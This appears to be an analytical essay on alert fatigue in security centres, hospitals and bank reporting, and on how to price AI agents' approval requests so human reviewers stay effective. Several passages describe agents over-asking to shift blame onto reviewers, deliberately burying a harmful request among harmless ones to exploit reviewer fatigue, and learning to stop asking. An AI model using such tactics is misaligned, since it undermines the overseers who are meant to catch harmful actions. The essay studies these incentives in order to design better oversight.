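Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often raise false alarms, and 12 agreed that most intrusion-detection systems produce an overwhelming number of alerts. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate. When the researchers asked what such figures meant, they found that most of these alarms were "benign triggers", meaning the tool had correctly spotted the pattern it was built to detect, but the activity was legitimate. One customer sold a piece of furniture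 called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a command that attackers use to destroy a database. The analysts couldn't switch the alarm off without missing real attacks of this kind.

The detector had made no error, so a more accurate one would not solve this problem. The analyst has to know the customer's business. Judging many requests from agents takes similar knowledge. A command that deletes a folder can be routine or disastrous, depending on what the user keeps there.

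Larger surveys have found similar complaints. Yang, Iyer and Wang (2024) cite a 2021 report by the research firm Forrester on 2,303 security staff, of whom 51% felt their team was overwhelmed by alerts and 55% were not entirely confident in their ability to prioritize and respond to them. But interviewees in an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues did not regard false alarms as a significant problem, and Alahmadi and colleagues designed their study partly to explain that result.

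*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 publications. Its evidence that analysts make worse decisions under a stream of false alarms comes from analysts' perceptions and practitioners' reports. It defines this decline as the difference between an analyst's accuracy at the start of a shift and later in it. It also cites one large centre where only about one in 10,000 daily alerts had any link to a real attack.

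People's reports of fatigue can mislead in either direction. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a participant said that staff felt no fatigue from their record system's alerts because the alerts were so poor that nobody relied on them. People may feel no fatigue because they have stopped reading the warnings. Other participants complained more about the timing of alerts than the number. A doctor who opens a patient's record for a specific purpose quickly dismisses an alert about something else, even if it is relevant.

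### How analysts perform in tests

A few researchers have measured performance directly. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 52 volunteers, recruited mainly from computing courses and a university's IT security office, played junior analysts. Each reviewed 50 alarms about a user who had logged in from two distant cities within a short time, and decided which ones to pass to a senior colleague. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. Because both groups reviewed the same number of alarms, the experiment isolates the effect of a higher share of false ones.

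The typical volunteer caught about 85% of the genuine threats in both groups. The average was 78% in the group with fewer false alarms and 69% in the other. That gap could be chance, but with about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real decline. In the group with fewer false alarms, 80% of the cases that a typical volunteer passed on were genuine, a clear difference from 33% in the other group. There was also a clear difference in time, with the volunteers who had more false alarms taking about 40% longer (18.8 minutes against 13.4). One of them said they passed on many doubtful cases to avoid missing a threat.

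The two groups rated their workload and frustration about the same, even though one had worked 40% longer. This is another reason to treat people's ratings of their own fatigue separately from their performance.

The result may not hold when threats are very rare. The paper contrasts it with an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which people detected fewer fraudulent e-mails as these became scarcer, though the effect appeared only when 99% of all the e-mails were harmless. Practice with rare threats may also leave people worse at recognizing them. The paper describes a study by Dutt and colleagues in which people who had trained on a set of alarms where 52% were real later caught more threats than people who had trained on a set where only 12% were real.

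*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) tested 12 employees of a security centre on alarms from their own network. They judged 83% of the cases correctly but could rarely give a correct justification. Experience may let analysts sort familiar alarms without working out the reason, and that skill is likely to fail on an attack that looks like everyday traffic.

### Which explanation fits best

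The best-supported explanation is that too few of the alerts matter. Doctors respond very differently to the same warning depending on what they know about the patient, and in the controlled experiment, reducing only the share of alerts that mattered made people slower and less precise. Repeated alerts also reduce acceptance, mostly when the person has already answered the question.

The number of alerts may also have an effect of its own, judging by the figures on public-health messages. But Ancker and colleagues cite an influential review that found no relation across studies between how many alerts doctors got and what share they overrode. The evidence that alerts become less effective just with time is mixed. The response to the trial-recruitment alerts and the effect of the warfarin block both faded, but five of the six new reminders and the painkiller warnings showed no such pattern.

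A hospital or security team should therefore start by removing or demoting the alerts least likely to matter, and by not repeating questions that someone has already settled. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested a way to do this for security alerts. In one company's network, six detection rules had produced 15,060 alerts in a week. Their method scores each alert, and analysts work down the list from the highest score until they run out of time. An alert scores higher if its type is rare, if several different rules have fired on the same machine at about the same time, or if it doesn't recur at regular intervals the way alerts from automatic maintenance do. The score also depends on the severity that the rule's author assigned and the number of recent alerts on the machine.

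Across eight collections of alerts, the best combination ranked a true alert above a false one 92% of the time on average. Sorting by severity alone did so 72% of the time, and a random order would do so 50% of the time. Uetz and colleagues tested the ranking on recorded data and did not observe analysts using it, so it is still unclear whether it helps people catch more attacks. Analysts would also leave a low-ranked attack unread on a busy day.

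### What carries over to agents

These findings suggest that removing harmless requests would save reviewers a good deal of time but might not help them catch more of the harmful ones. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a price on asking removes nine tenths of the harmless requests. The reviewer then has about a tenth as much to read, but about 100 harmless requests remain for each harmful one. That means 99% of requests are still harmless, and Sawyer and Hancock found that detection suffered at that level. To change what reviewers expect, a designer would have to remove far more than nine tenths of the harmless requests without losing the harmful ones.

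When a hospital alert comes back for the same patient and the same drugs, the doctor's earlier answer usually still applies. But an agent can run the same command twice and get different effects. One command in Wauters's game, for example, ran whatever script the project had stored under a certain name. Agent software can safely reuse an earlier approval only if it can tell that neither the action nor its effects have changed.

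Doctors usually know things about the patient that the alert's rule leaves out, which is why so many of their overrides are sound. But a person reviewing an agent's command often has less information than the agent about the steps that led up to it, so a high approval rate for agents is less reassuring than an equally high override rate in a hospital.

The hospital studies don't show whether a price would restrain whoever sends the requests. A drug-safety rule fires when its conditions are met, gains nothing by firing, and would fire just as often if each alert carried a price. By contrast, hospital staff who hesitate to call for help choose whether to send the signal, as do analysts at security companies that watch other firms' networks, who decide which alarms to pass on to the customer. Several of these analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that they felt pressure to report every suspicious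 alarm, because a missed attack could make them look incompetent or lead to a fine. If the alarm turns out to be false, most of the wasted time is the customer's.

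## Why would an agent ask too often when asking is free?

Like the security analysts who feel pressure to report every suspicious alarm, an agent that can ask for free may have more to lose by not asking than by asking.

### The agent's rule

Suppose an agent is about to take an action that has a chance *p* of being harmful, and that it counts harm as a loss of *L* points. If it acts without asking, it expects to lose *pL*. If it asks, it pays the request price *c*, and the reviewer refuses a harmful action with probability *r*, the catch rate. Harm then gets through only in the remaining 1 − *r* of harmful cases, so the agent expects to lose *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. Asking costs it less when

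*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

The left side is the expected benefit of review, as the agent counts it. The rule leaves out the time the agent loses while it waits and the chance that the reviewer refuses a safe action.

When asking is free, the agent would ask before every action that carries any risk, as long as the reviewer catches at least some harm. It would stop and ask even if the action had a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong.

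In an invented case of 1,000 actions, 900 carry a 0.1% risk of harm, 90 carry a 2% risk and 10 carry a 30% risk. The agent counts each harm as a loss of 100 points, and the reviewer catches 90% of harmful actions. The expected benefit of asking is 0.09 points for a low-risk action, 1.8 for a medium-risk one and 27 for a high-risk one.

| Request price | Requests | Harmful actions among them, on average | Harmful actions refused, on average |
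|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 100 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 10 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

When asking is free, about one request in 175 concerns a harmful action, compared with about one in 21 at a price of 1. The 900 low-risk requests together prevent harm worth 81 points. If reading a request costs the reviewer the equivalent of one point, those requests cost 900 points, so all of them are over-asking. The agent has no incentive to avoid them because the reviewer bears that cost.

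The table assumes that the reviewer reads the thousandth request as carefully as the first. If reading 1,000 requests instead of 100 pushed the catch rate below about 76%, the reviewer would stop fewer harmful actions when asking is free than at a price of 1, despite seeing all of them. Anthropic's testers showed a much steeper relative fall within a session, though fatigue may not explain all of it.

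An agent that can ask for free would not adjust to this. Even if the catch rate dropped to 5%, asking would still bring a small benefit, so the agent would keep asking about everything. At a price of 1, only the ten riskiest actions would still be worth asking about after the same drop.

The rule describes an agent that weighs its expected losses correctly. Language models may not do this, and experiments have tested whether they do.

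### Takáts's model of "crying wolf"

Economists have studied the same imbalance in banking. US law requires banks to report transactions that look suspicious. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modelled what happens when the government fines banks for failing to report transactions that turn out to be money laundering, but never for reporting innocent customers.

In the model, the bank can pay to examine a transaction, which then looks either suspicious or ordinary. This impression is right more often than not, but never certain. The bank then decides whether to file a report, which also costs something. The government sees only whether a report exists, because a short form cannot convey everything the bank's staff know. Investigation is expensive, so the government investigates transactions harder when they are more likely to be laundering.

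With no fine, the bank does not examine transactions. With a moderate fine, it examines them and reports only those that look suspicious, which is the best outcome. With a very high fine, it may also report transactions that look ordinary, since any of them could still be laundering. It reports one of these when the chance that it is laundering, times the chance that the government would find out, times the fine, exceeds the cost of filing.

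For example, suppose ten of 1,000 transactions are laundering and the bank's impression is right 90% of the time. On average, 108 transactions will look suspicious, and nine of those are laundering. The other 892 look ordinary, and one of them is laundering. If the bank reports only the suspicious ones, one report in 12 is of real laundering. If it reports everything, one in 100 is, which is no better than picking transactions at random.

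Suppose that filing a report costs $50 and that the government would uncover 1% of the laundering among unreported transactions. An unreported transaction that looks ordinary then has a one-in-89,200 chance of bringing a fine, so the bank will report everything once the fine passes about $4.5 million. Under the model's assumptions about investigation costs, the government would uncover nearly seven of the ten cases if the bank reports selectively, but fewer than one if it reports everything, because no single report would justify much effort.

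So as the fine increases, prosecutions first rise and then fall back to where they started. Takáts calls this the "Information Laffer curve", after the idea that tax revenue rises and then falls as the tax rate goes up. In the model, very high fines leave society worse off than no fines at all, because the bank pays to examine and report transactions and the government learns nothing from the reports.

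### Lower fines or a fee for reporting

The simplest remedy is to lower the fine. Takáts also suggests a safe harbour, a period in which supervisors promise not to fine banks that have reported well.

Lowering the fine does not always work, because it must be large enough to make the bank examine its transactions as well as report them. If filing is far cheaper than examining, any fine that large will also make the bank report everything. The government can then charge a fee for each report, so that the bank reports only transactions that look suspicious. It could return the money to the banks as a group, which would keep the incentive without making the industry poorer.

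In the model, the fine for staying silent should be lower for crimes that do more damage. The government investigates those crimes harder, so a bank that doesn't report them is already more likely to get caught. The United States did the opposite after the attacks of September 2001, when it raised the fine.

### An agent punished only for unapproved harm

A designer could put an agent in the bank's position by penalizing it for harm it causes without permission, but not for harm that a reviewer approved. This may seem fair because the reviewer made the decision. An agent that acts without asking still expects to lose *pL*, but one that asks loses only *c*, whatever happens next. The agent therefore asks when *pL* > *c*, and the catch rate no longer affects its decision.

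An agent that counts only unapproved harm would gain from asking even if the reviewer approved everything unread, because approved harm wouldn't count against it. In the 1,000-action case, with a price of 1 and a catch rate of 5%, this agent would make 100 requests, while one that counted all harm would make ten. The extra 90 requests would do little for the user and would mainly shift the blame to the reviewer.

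Takáts sees the same incentive behind product warnings. Customers can sue a firm for leaving out a warning, but nobody sues over a needless one, so firms add more warnings and people stop reading them.

Over-asking is easier for an agent than over-reporting is for the banks in the model, because an agent can ask without looking into anything. A bank has to examine a transaction before reporting it, since the form requires details. In the earlier case of the old branches, the agent could ask "May I delete these?" without first checking whether anyone still used them. If checking takes effort and asking is free, the agent may leave the checking to the reviewer.

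The government in the model sees only that a report exists, but an agent's reviewer can read the command and may spot the dangerous one among many. Requests can therefore still be useful when the agent asks about everything. They become nearly worthless if the text gives no clue to the danger, as when an innocent-looking file name hides confidential data, or if the reviewer has stopped reading.

### What happened to US bank reports

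To test the model, Takáts compared US fines, reports and prosecutions. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury agency that receives the reports, imposed $0.1 million in fines for neglected reporting in 2002 and $35 million in 2004. The yearly number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined.

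FinCEN complained in 2005 that banks were filing reports to protect themselves, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". This complaint is more direct evidence than the national totals. The totals cover only a few years, and after September 2001 investigators may have turned to cases that did not end in a money-laundering charge.

US financial institutions increased their filings of suspicious activity reports from 4.3 million in the 2022 fiscal year to 4.8 million in 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Of the investigations that the tax authority's criminal division opened in 2025, 11.7% began with a report from a financial institution, and 88.6% had a main suspect who was the subject of such a report.

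Critics and defenders of the system each prefer one of these percentages. Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, estimates that all the reports filed in a year started only about 275 of the division's investigations. This comparison is too harsh, because most of the 28.7 million are routine notices of large cash payments, while the estimate covers only investigations that began with a suspicious activity report. It is fairer to count only the 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, which gives about one investigation for every 17,000 reports. Even that ignores the other agencies that use the reports. The defenders' percentage is also flawed, because a report on the main suspect may have added nothing to the case. GAO (2024), the US Congress's auditor, found that the government lacks the comprehensive data needed to tell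 whether its efforts against financial crime are effective.

A bank report that nobody reads on arrival can still help years later when a name in it comes up, and investigators searched the database of reports 63.9 million times in 2025. An approval request protects the user only if somebody reads it before the agent acts. Over-asking by agents should therefore do more damage than over-reporting by banks.

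### The Dutch exception

In the Netherlands, by contrast, reporting fell for a time. Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, compared the two countries after both had given banks more discretion over what to report. Excluding the many small money transfers, Dutch reports fell from 50,631 in 2005 to 25,093 in 2007. Convictions for money laundering rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007. After checking the banks' 2007 reports, the Dutch authorities judged almost half of them suspicious.

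The maximum Dutch fine for failing to report was €150,000, and the authorities rarely imposed any. US banks had paid between $24 million and $80 million in single cases. Takáts would predict this pattern.

The two countries also differ in other ways. When the Netherlands gave banks more discretion, it also raised the threshold for automatically reporting certain transactions from €10,000 to €15,000, which alone would have cut the number of reports. Dutch officials could check each report against police, tax and social security records, which helped them pick out the real cases. Unger and van Waarden also point to the less punitive Dutch legal culture, and doubt that the United States could lower its fines as easily as the model implies.

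The Dutch exception doesn't seem to have lasted. FIU-the Netherlands, the agency that receives the reports, counted almost 3.5 million in 2024, up from just over 2 million the year before, according to its *Annual review 2024*. The number of transactions it declared suspicious fell from 180,578 to 118,408 over the same year. DNB, the Dutch central bank, describes a widening range of enforcement powers and a sharp rise in banks' reports. In March 2026 the national audit office concluded that the strict controls did not always lead to useful investigations, according to Dutch News' *Banks urged to focus money laundering checks on high risk cases* (2026).

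The rise in enforcement and reports and the fall in suspicious cases are consistent with crying wolf but don't prove it. The totals include reports that a fixed rule required, and only reports that someone chose to make can be evidence of fear of punishment. The number declared suspicious also depends on how many reports the agency's analysts can review, so it could fall even if the reports were as good as before.

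### Pressure can also bring in useful reports

The best evidence against the simple explanation comes from Italy. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) studied 736 banks in 2012 and 2013, when supervisors inspected 325 of them. It compared each inspected bank's reports before and after the visit with those of similar banks that had no inspection.

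Inspected banks filed about 18% more reports. Reports that the Italian authority rated as high-risk and those it rated as low-risk rose by similar amounts, and the high-risk share did not clearly change. If the banks had merely been protecting themselves, the extra reports should have been mostly poor ones. The increase came from banks that faced disciplinary action after an inspection, such as a letter of reprimand or a fine. Inspections that ended without action had no clear effect.

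After an inspection, the banks filed 17% more reports that they rated high-risk, but only 7% more that they rated low-risk. The authority's ratings showed no such shift. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks either believed the new cases were more serious or wanted to look more diligent. Designers who let agents label their own requests as urgent should expect the same problem, because agents lose nothing by using the label either.

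Gara and colleagues all worked for the Bank of Italy or its financial intelligence unit, which carry out the inspections. *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) is more pessimistic about Italy in 2009–2012, concluding that needless reports had probably increased while missed cases had decreased. It infers the fall in missed cases from a theoretical model, because nobody can count undetected laundering. The study by Gara and colleagues has the stronger design, since it compares banks with and without inspections and uses a rating for each report.

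The Italian result is consistent with Takáts's model, in which pressure helps until it becomes excessive. But none of these studies measures where that point lies, so a rise in useful reports can be attributed to pressure below it and a fall to pressure above it. This makes the model hard to refute with national statistics.

A designer could raise the penalty for harm in steps and check what share of the additional requests involve risky actions. If that share doesn't fall, the agent was asking too little before. If nearly all of the additional requests are for harmless actions, the penalty for harm is too high or the penalty for asking is too low.

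US policy has recently moved towards weaker enforcement rather than fees. *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes proposals to focus supervision more on "significant or systemic" failures and less on isolated ones. For a single missed transaction, this would have much the same effect as a lower fine.

### Many agents and one reviewer

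The examples so far involve a single bank or agent, but people can run several agents at once, and a company may have one team answering requests from hundreds. Van Zandt (2004), in *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication*, studied how people who send messages can overload those who receive them. As messages become cheaper to send, the receiver's attention becomes the scarce resource, and overload arises because each sender decides separately how much to send.

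Suppose ten agents each send five serious requests a day to a shared reviewer, who can read 50. If one agent adds a minor request, the reviewer has to leave one of the 51 unread. If that one is chosen at random, there is an 88% chance that it is another agent's serious request and a 10% chance that it is one of the sender's own serious requests. An agent that cares only about its own tasks would send the minor request if it were worth more than a tenth as much as a serious one, but the group would benefit only if it were worth more than a serious one.

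The effect gets worse as the number of agents grows. If a hundred agents shared a reviewer who can read 500 requests, the agent sending a request would bear only a hundredth of the crowding it causes. Even a single agent can ask too often if it decides on each request separately and ignores how today's questions affect the attention left for tomorrow's.

A charge makes the sender think about whether the message is worth reading. Van Zandt describes this as moving the work of screening from receivers to senders, who know what their messages contain. When sending costs little, a tax on messages can make every sender better off, because their important messages compete with fewer others. This holds if the senders know enough about the receivers, or if they get the proceeds back in amounts that don't depend on what they send. These payments therefore don't refund the charge for any particular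 message.

The argument is weaker if the agent is a poor judge of risk. It may know less than the reviewer about what the user meant or which files matter. If it can't tell a 0.1% risk from a 2% risk, a price will make it ask less often, but it won't know which requests to drop.

Senders may also overload the receiver on purpose. In *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload*, Persson (2013) shows in a model that competition between information suppliers can leave a decision-maker knowing less, and that even a single supplier may cause overload deliberately. Unger and van Waarden raise the possibility that banks could hide a valued customer among thousands of needless reports. An agent could likewise hide a harmful request among many harmless ones. A price per request would discourage this only if the agent minds paying.

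### When free asking does no harm

If an agent's score falls with the time it takes, waiting for an answer works like a price, even if the designer charges nothing. If *d* is the loss from delay, the agent asks when *p* × *r* × *L* > *c* + *d*. In the 1,000-action case, losing one point to delay reduces the agent's requests from 1,000 to 100 without any charge.

Adding a price of 1 would then make the agent ask too rarely. The combined cost would be 2, slightly more than the 1.8 points that a request about a medium-risk action is worth, so the agent would ask about only the ten riskiest actions. It would take the other 90 without review, and on average 1.8 of them would be harmful. A designer should therefore find out what already discourages an agent from asking before adding a price.

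Takáts's model has the same feature. FinCEN estimated that filing a US report took a bank employee between half an hour and three hours. If filing takes enough effort compared with examining the transaction, a suitable fine leads banks to report selectively, and no fee is needed. The model also implies that software that makes filing quicker removes this deterrent to excessive reporting. Approval requests have almost no such deterrent, because an agent can write one in seconds.

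Delay deters an agent from asking only if its training or instructions make time matter to it. Claude Code waits for an answer with no time limit, and the wait by itself doesn't penalize the model, but the user loses time.

Free asking is also harmless when an agent has little to ask about. If it takes five risky actions a week, its reviewer can read all five requests with care, including any that turn out to be pointless. An agent that loses nothing when it causes harm has no reason to ask too often.

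## How high should the price be?

The price of a request should equal the total harm from the use of the reviewer's attention, the delay to the task, and any worsening of later reviews. An agent that faces this price and judges risks correctly will ask only when the benefit of review exceeds that harm. It will ask too often if the price is lower and too rarely if the price is higher.

A designer can estimate attention and delay with a clock, but the effect on later requests takes a short calculation. Suppose one more request lowers the reviewer's catch rate on later requests by *δ*. For each later request, multiply the chance of harm by the size of the harm, and call the total *H*. The extra request then lets through *δ* × *H* more harm, so the price should be

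*c* = *a* + *d* + *δH*

where *a* is the cost of the attention and *d* is the cost of the delay. The designer should leave out *d* if the agent's score already falls while it waits.

The figures from Anthropic's testers give a rough idea of the last term. Their catch rate fell from about 17% to about 5% over 50 prompts. If the prompts caused the whole fall, each one lowered the rate by about 0.24 percentage points on average. Suppose ten more requests remain in the session, each with a 2% chance of destroying ten hours of work, like the branch deletion from earlier. Together they put two hours of work at risk on average, so the mistakes missed because of one extra prompt would destroy about 17 seconds of work on average, less than the minute it takes to read the prompt. If each mistake would destroy 100 hours instead, the average loss from the same prompt would be almost three minutes.

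### The 1,000 actions with a tiring reviewer

In the earlier case of 1,000 actions, the reviewer caught 90% of harmful actions no matter how many requests arrived. Suppose instead that the reviewer catches 90% when there are up to 100 requests but only 30% when there are 1,000. On average, 5.7 of the 1,000 actions are harmful.

| Request price | Requests | Harmful actions nobody reviews | Harmful actions the reviewer approves | Total that get through |
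|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 3.99 | 3.99 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 1.38 |
| 20 | 10 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 3.0 |

When asking is free, almost three times as many harmful actions get through as at a price of 1, even though the reviewer sees every one of them. At a price of 20 the reviewer is fresh, but the agent takes almost half of the harmful actions without asking.

The 900 low-risk requests cut the reviewer's catch rate on the other 100 requests from 90% to 30%, which lets through 2.88 more harmful actions. At 100 points per harmful action, that is 288 points of harm, or 0.32 points per low-risk request. Adding one point for reading time gives a price of 1.32 points. The reviewer catches only 0.27 harmful actions among the 900, so each low-risk request prevents just 0.03 points of harm. Even without counting reading time, these requests therefore do more harm than good.

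The price does not have to be exact. Any price between 0.09 and 1.8 points would produce the same 100 requests, because no action in the example has a review benefit in that range. Above 27 points, the agent would never ask and all 5.7 harmful actions would go ahead, which is worse than letting it ask for free. Real actions don't fall into three neat groups, so the number of requests would change more gradually with the price.

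### A price that changes with the queue

A fixed price is right only on average, because a request costs more when other requests are waiting. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) criticise earlier research for treating the cost of asking a person as a constant. A constant cost may suit crowdsourcing, where a company pays for each answer, but a hospital or fraud department has a fixed team, so each task sent to it delays the ones behind it.

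In one model, tasks arrive at random, each with a score for how likely the software is to get it wrong. A controller either lets the software handle the task or sends it to a human team. Sending it costs a fixed fee for labour and lengthens the queue, and the cost of waiting grows at least in proportion to the queue's length. The controller should send a task when the expected loss from leaving it to the software exceeds the fee plus the cost of the added delay, which is called the "shadow price" of the team's capacity.

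Wang and Rachev prove that the risk score at which a task is worth sending for review should rise with the backlog. It should fall when the software becomes less reliable, because the same score then means more danger. They also find that if tasks arrive fast enough and the software is unreliable enough, no rule for sending tasks can maintain safety without the queue growing forever. Changing the price won't help a company in that position, which needs more reviewers or fewer risky actions.

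The reviewers in this model can be slow, but they never get tired and their mistakes do no harm. If they did get tired, a needless request in the morning could make them review every later request less carefully. The part of the price that covers fatigue would therefore depend on how much risk is still to come, and would fall to zero by the last request of the day. The part that covers delay depends on how many requests are waiting.

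A changing price also requires giving the agent more information. A model trained with a penalty for asking can adjust to the queue only if its input includes the queue's length.

### Turan's simulated reviewer

Turan, who compared the two guards described at the start, also tested how many actions a guard should send to a reviewer who gets tired. Turan labelled 125 actions by a coding agent, judging 42 safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 bad enough to block. Many were deliberately hard to judge, including 23 that were disguised or adversarial. The guard scores each action's risk from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. It sends the reviewer every action that scores at or above a threshold.

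The simulated reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

where *ℓ* is the number of requests so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th request and then gets two percentage points worse with each one. By the 65th request the catch rate is down to 20%, where it stays.

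| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when sending everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan counts letting a blocked action through as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, so without fatigue the guard should send almost everything. When fatigue is included, sending about two thirds is better than sending everything.

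The best share of actions to send for review is 64%, or 80 of the 125, even though the reviewer starts to tire after ten requests. It is this high because two thirds of the actions in the set are dangerous, and in the formula even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, so sending one is still better than not sending it. In ordinary work, where harmful commands are rare, the best share would probably be much lower.

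Turan assumed the shape and steepness of the fatigue curve in this simulation rather than measuring them, and acknowledges that the result follows from that choice. In the formula, the reviewer also starts out perfect. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, which is worse than Turan's reviewer at their most exhausted. Reviewers who start that low have less attention to lose, so the fatigue part of the price would be smaller for them than the simulation implies.

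People also disagree about which requests are needless. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in the roles of three reviewers. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. A price that suits one of these reviewers would make the agent ask too often or too rarely for the other.

Someone who wants a harmful action approved can also exploit fatigue on purpose, by raising the number of requests.

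### Handing cases to experts who get tired

Turan credits these ideas to research on "learning to defer", in which a system learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a human expert. Most of this research assumed that the expert is equally accurate all day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) dropped that assumption in a system called FALCON.

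FALCON and a simulated expert sort a series of 100 or 200 images. The expert improves a little while warming up, then gets worse along an S-shaped curve. FALCON counts the images it has passed to the expert and uses this count in each decision. Its training rewards correct answers over the whole session, so tiring the expert with easy images lowers FALCON's score when the hard ones arrive, and it needs no separate price for fatigue. An agent trained the same way on whole days of work, with a realistic reviewer, would need a price only for attention and delay.

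FALCON uses a price to keep the expert's workload within a range the designer chose, such as 55% to 65% of the images. During training, a penalty for passing images to the expert rises while the expert's share is above the range and falls once it is no longer too high. A second penalty discourages the system from passing on too few. This is useful to a designer who knows how many requests a reviewer can handle but can't put a price on each one. The method finds the price that produces the chosen workload, but it can't determine whether that workload is the right one.

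Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods by average accuracy across every division of work between system and expert. On a set of photographs in 100 categories, with training matched to the expert's pattern of fatigue, FALCON beat the best of the four by 0.8 percentage points when the expert barely tired, by 3.8 points with normal fatigue, and by 5.0 points when the expert's accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 images.

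The experts were simulated. One test used a fatigue curve from a study of people reading mammograms, whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, and FALCON outperformed the other methods in that test too. But the simulation treats every image as equally tiring and lets the expert recover only between sessions. Reading a long script would tire a reviewer more than approving a one-line command.

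*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) deals with limited capacity instead of fatigue. Its system, DeCCaF, divides possible cases of bank-account fraud between a classifier and nine simulated analysts, each of whom can take a fixed number per batch. It estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about each case, then assigns the whole batch at once to keep the expected cost of errors low. On average, the cost of errors was 8.4% lower than with the comparison methods.

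Some earlier systems attached a constant charge to each expert. Alves and colleagues argue that this doesn't work in a real office, where people work shifts and take days off. A charge tuned for a full team would send too many cases to a team with half its members away. Their system, DeCCaF, can take new limits on each person's caseload every day without retraining. However, its analysts are as accurate on their last case as on their first, so the designer has to set those limits.

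### The Oversight Game

In all these models the reviewer answers every request. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) also gives the reviewer a choice. At each step the agent chooses to "play" (act alone) or "ask", and at the same time the human chooses to "trust" or "oversee". If the agent asks and the human oversees, the human can let the agent's proposed action stand, replace it or shut the agent down. Otherwise the proposed action goes ahead.

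Both players receive the same reward at each step:

*R* = −*λ* × [unsafe action] − *c*ₐₛₖ × [agent asks] − *c*ₒᵥₑᵣ × [human oversees]

Each bracket is 1 if the event inside it happens and 0 otherwise. Here the agent bears the full cost of the human's effort, as the price principle requires. In one of the paper's experiments, an unsafe action costs 50 points, and asking and overseeing cost 0.1 each, so a review costs 0.2. A review that always prevents the unsafe action and has no effect on later steps is worthwhile when the chance of an unsafe action is above 0.4%.

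Their first theorem concerns an agent that stops asking in one situation and gains by it. The human can't lose from this change if two conditions hold. First, the game must have a "potential", a single function that rises or falls by exactly as much as a player's own payoff when only that player changes strategy. Second, the remainder of the human's payoff, after subtracting the potential, must not shrink when the agent asks less. This second condition, called the ask-burden assumption, means that the human must not benefit from questions for their own sake. A reviewer who is paid per request, or who learns the job by answering, might break it.

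If the agent gains by acting alone, the potential must have risen by the same amount. The human's payoff includes the same potential, and the rest of that payoff has not fallen, so the human is at least as well off.

When both players have the same reward, the theorem is almost trivial, because anything that raises the agent's reward also raises the person's. The hard part is writing a reward that matches what the person values. If the designer sets the penalty for asking ten times too high, the theorem still holds for the reward as written, but the agent will stay silent in cases where the person would have wanted it to ask.

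The second theorem shows that if the players can avoid every unsafe action, some pair of strategies does so with the least asking and overseeing. Neither player could then reduce the asking and overseeing alone without allowing an unsafe action. The theorem doesn't show that the players will find these strategies.

The players can also get stuck in a bad outcome where the agent never asks and the human never oversees, because neither gains by changing alone. If only the agent changes and starts asking, it loses 0.1 points and the action goes ahead anyway. If only the human changes and starts overseeing, they lose 0.1 points and have no request to act on. This is true however large the penalty for unsafe actions is. An agent whose reviewer approves everything is in the same position, since at any price above zero it does better by not asking.

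In the experiments, the players found the good arrangement. The simpler experiment used an agent that had learned to cross a grid along dirt paths. Overman and Bayati then placed lava at three points on its route. Their simulated human recognised lava but didn't know where the agent was going, and could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. Within 2,500 rounds of training, the rate of unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero. Both players intervened about half of the time at first and 28.2% of the time by the end.

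The other experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant works with tools such as e-mail or a smart lock, and the user's instructions leave out something important. A language model learned when to ask, and a separately trained copy of it played the user. Over ten training runs, the model asked at an average of 99.4% of the risky points and 3.9% of the safe ones, though in the worst run it asked at 19.3% of the safe points. So a model can learn to ask selectively when its reward penalizes both asking and harm.

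But the scenarios had fixed labels for which points were risky, and the rewards were based on those labels. The model playing the human also chose to oversee at 99.8% of the risky points. With a real reviewer who approves most dangerous commands, the agent would get much less reward for asking and might learn to stop asking.

### When the reviewer can't see the danger

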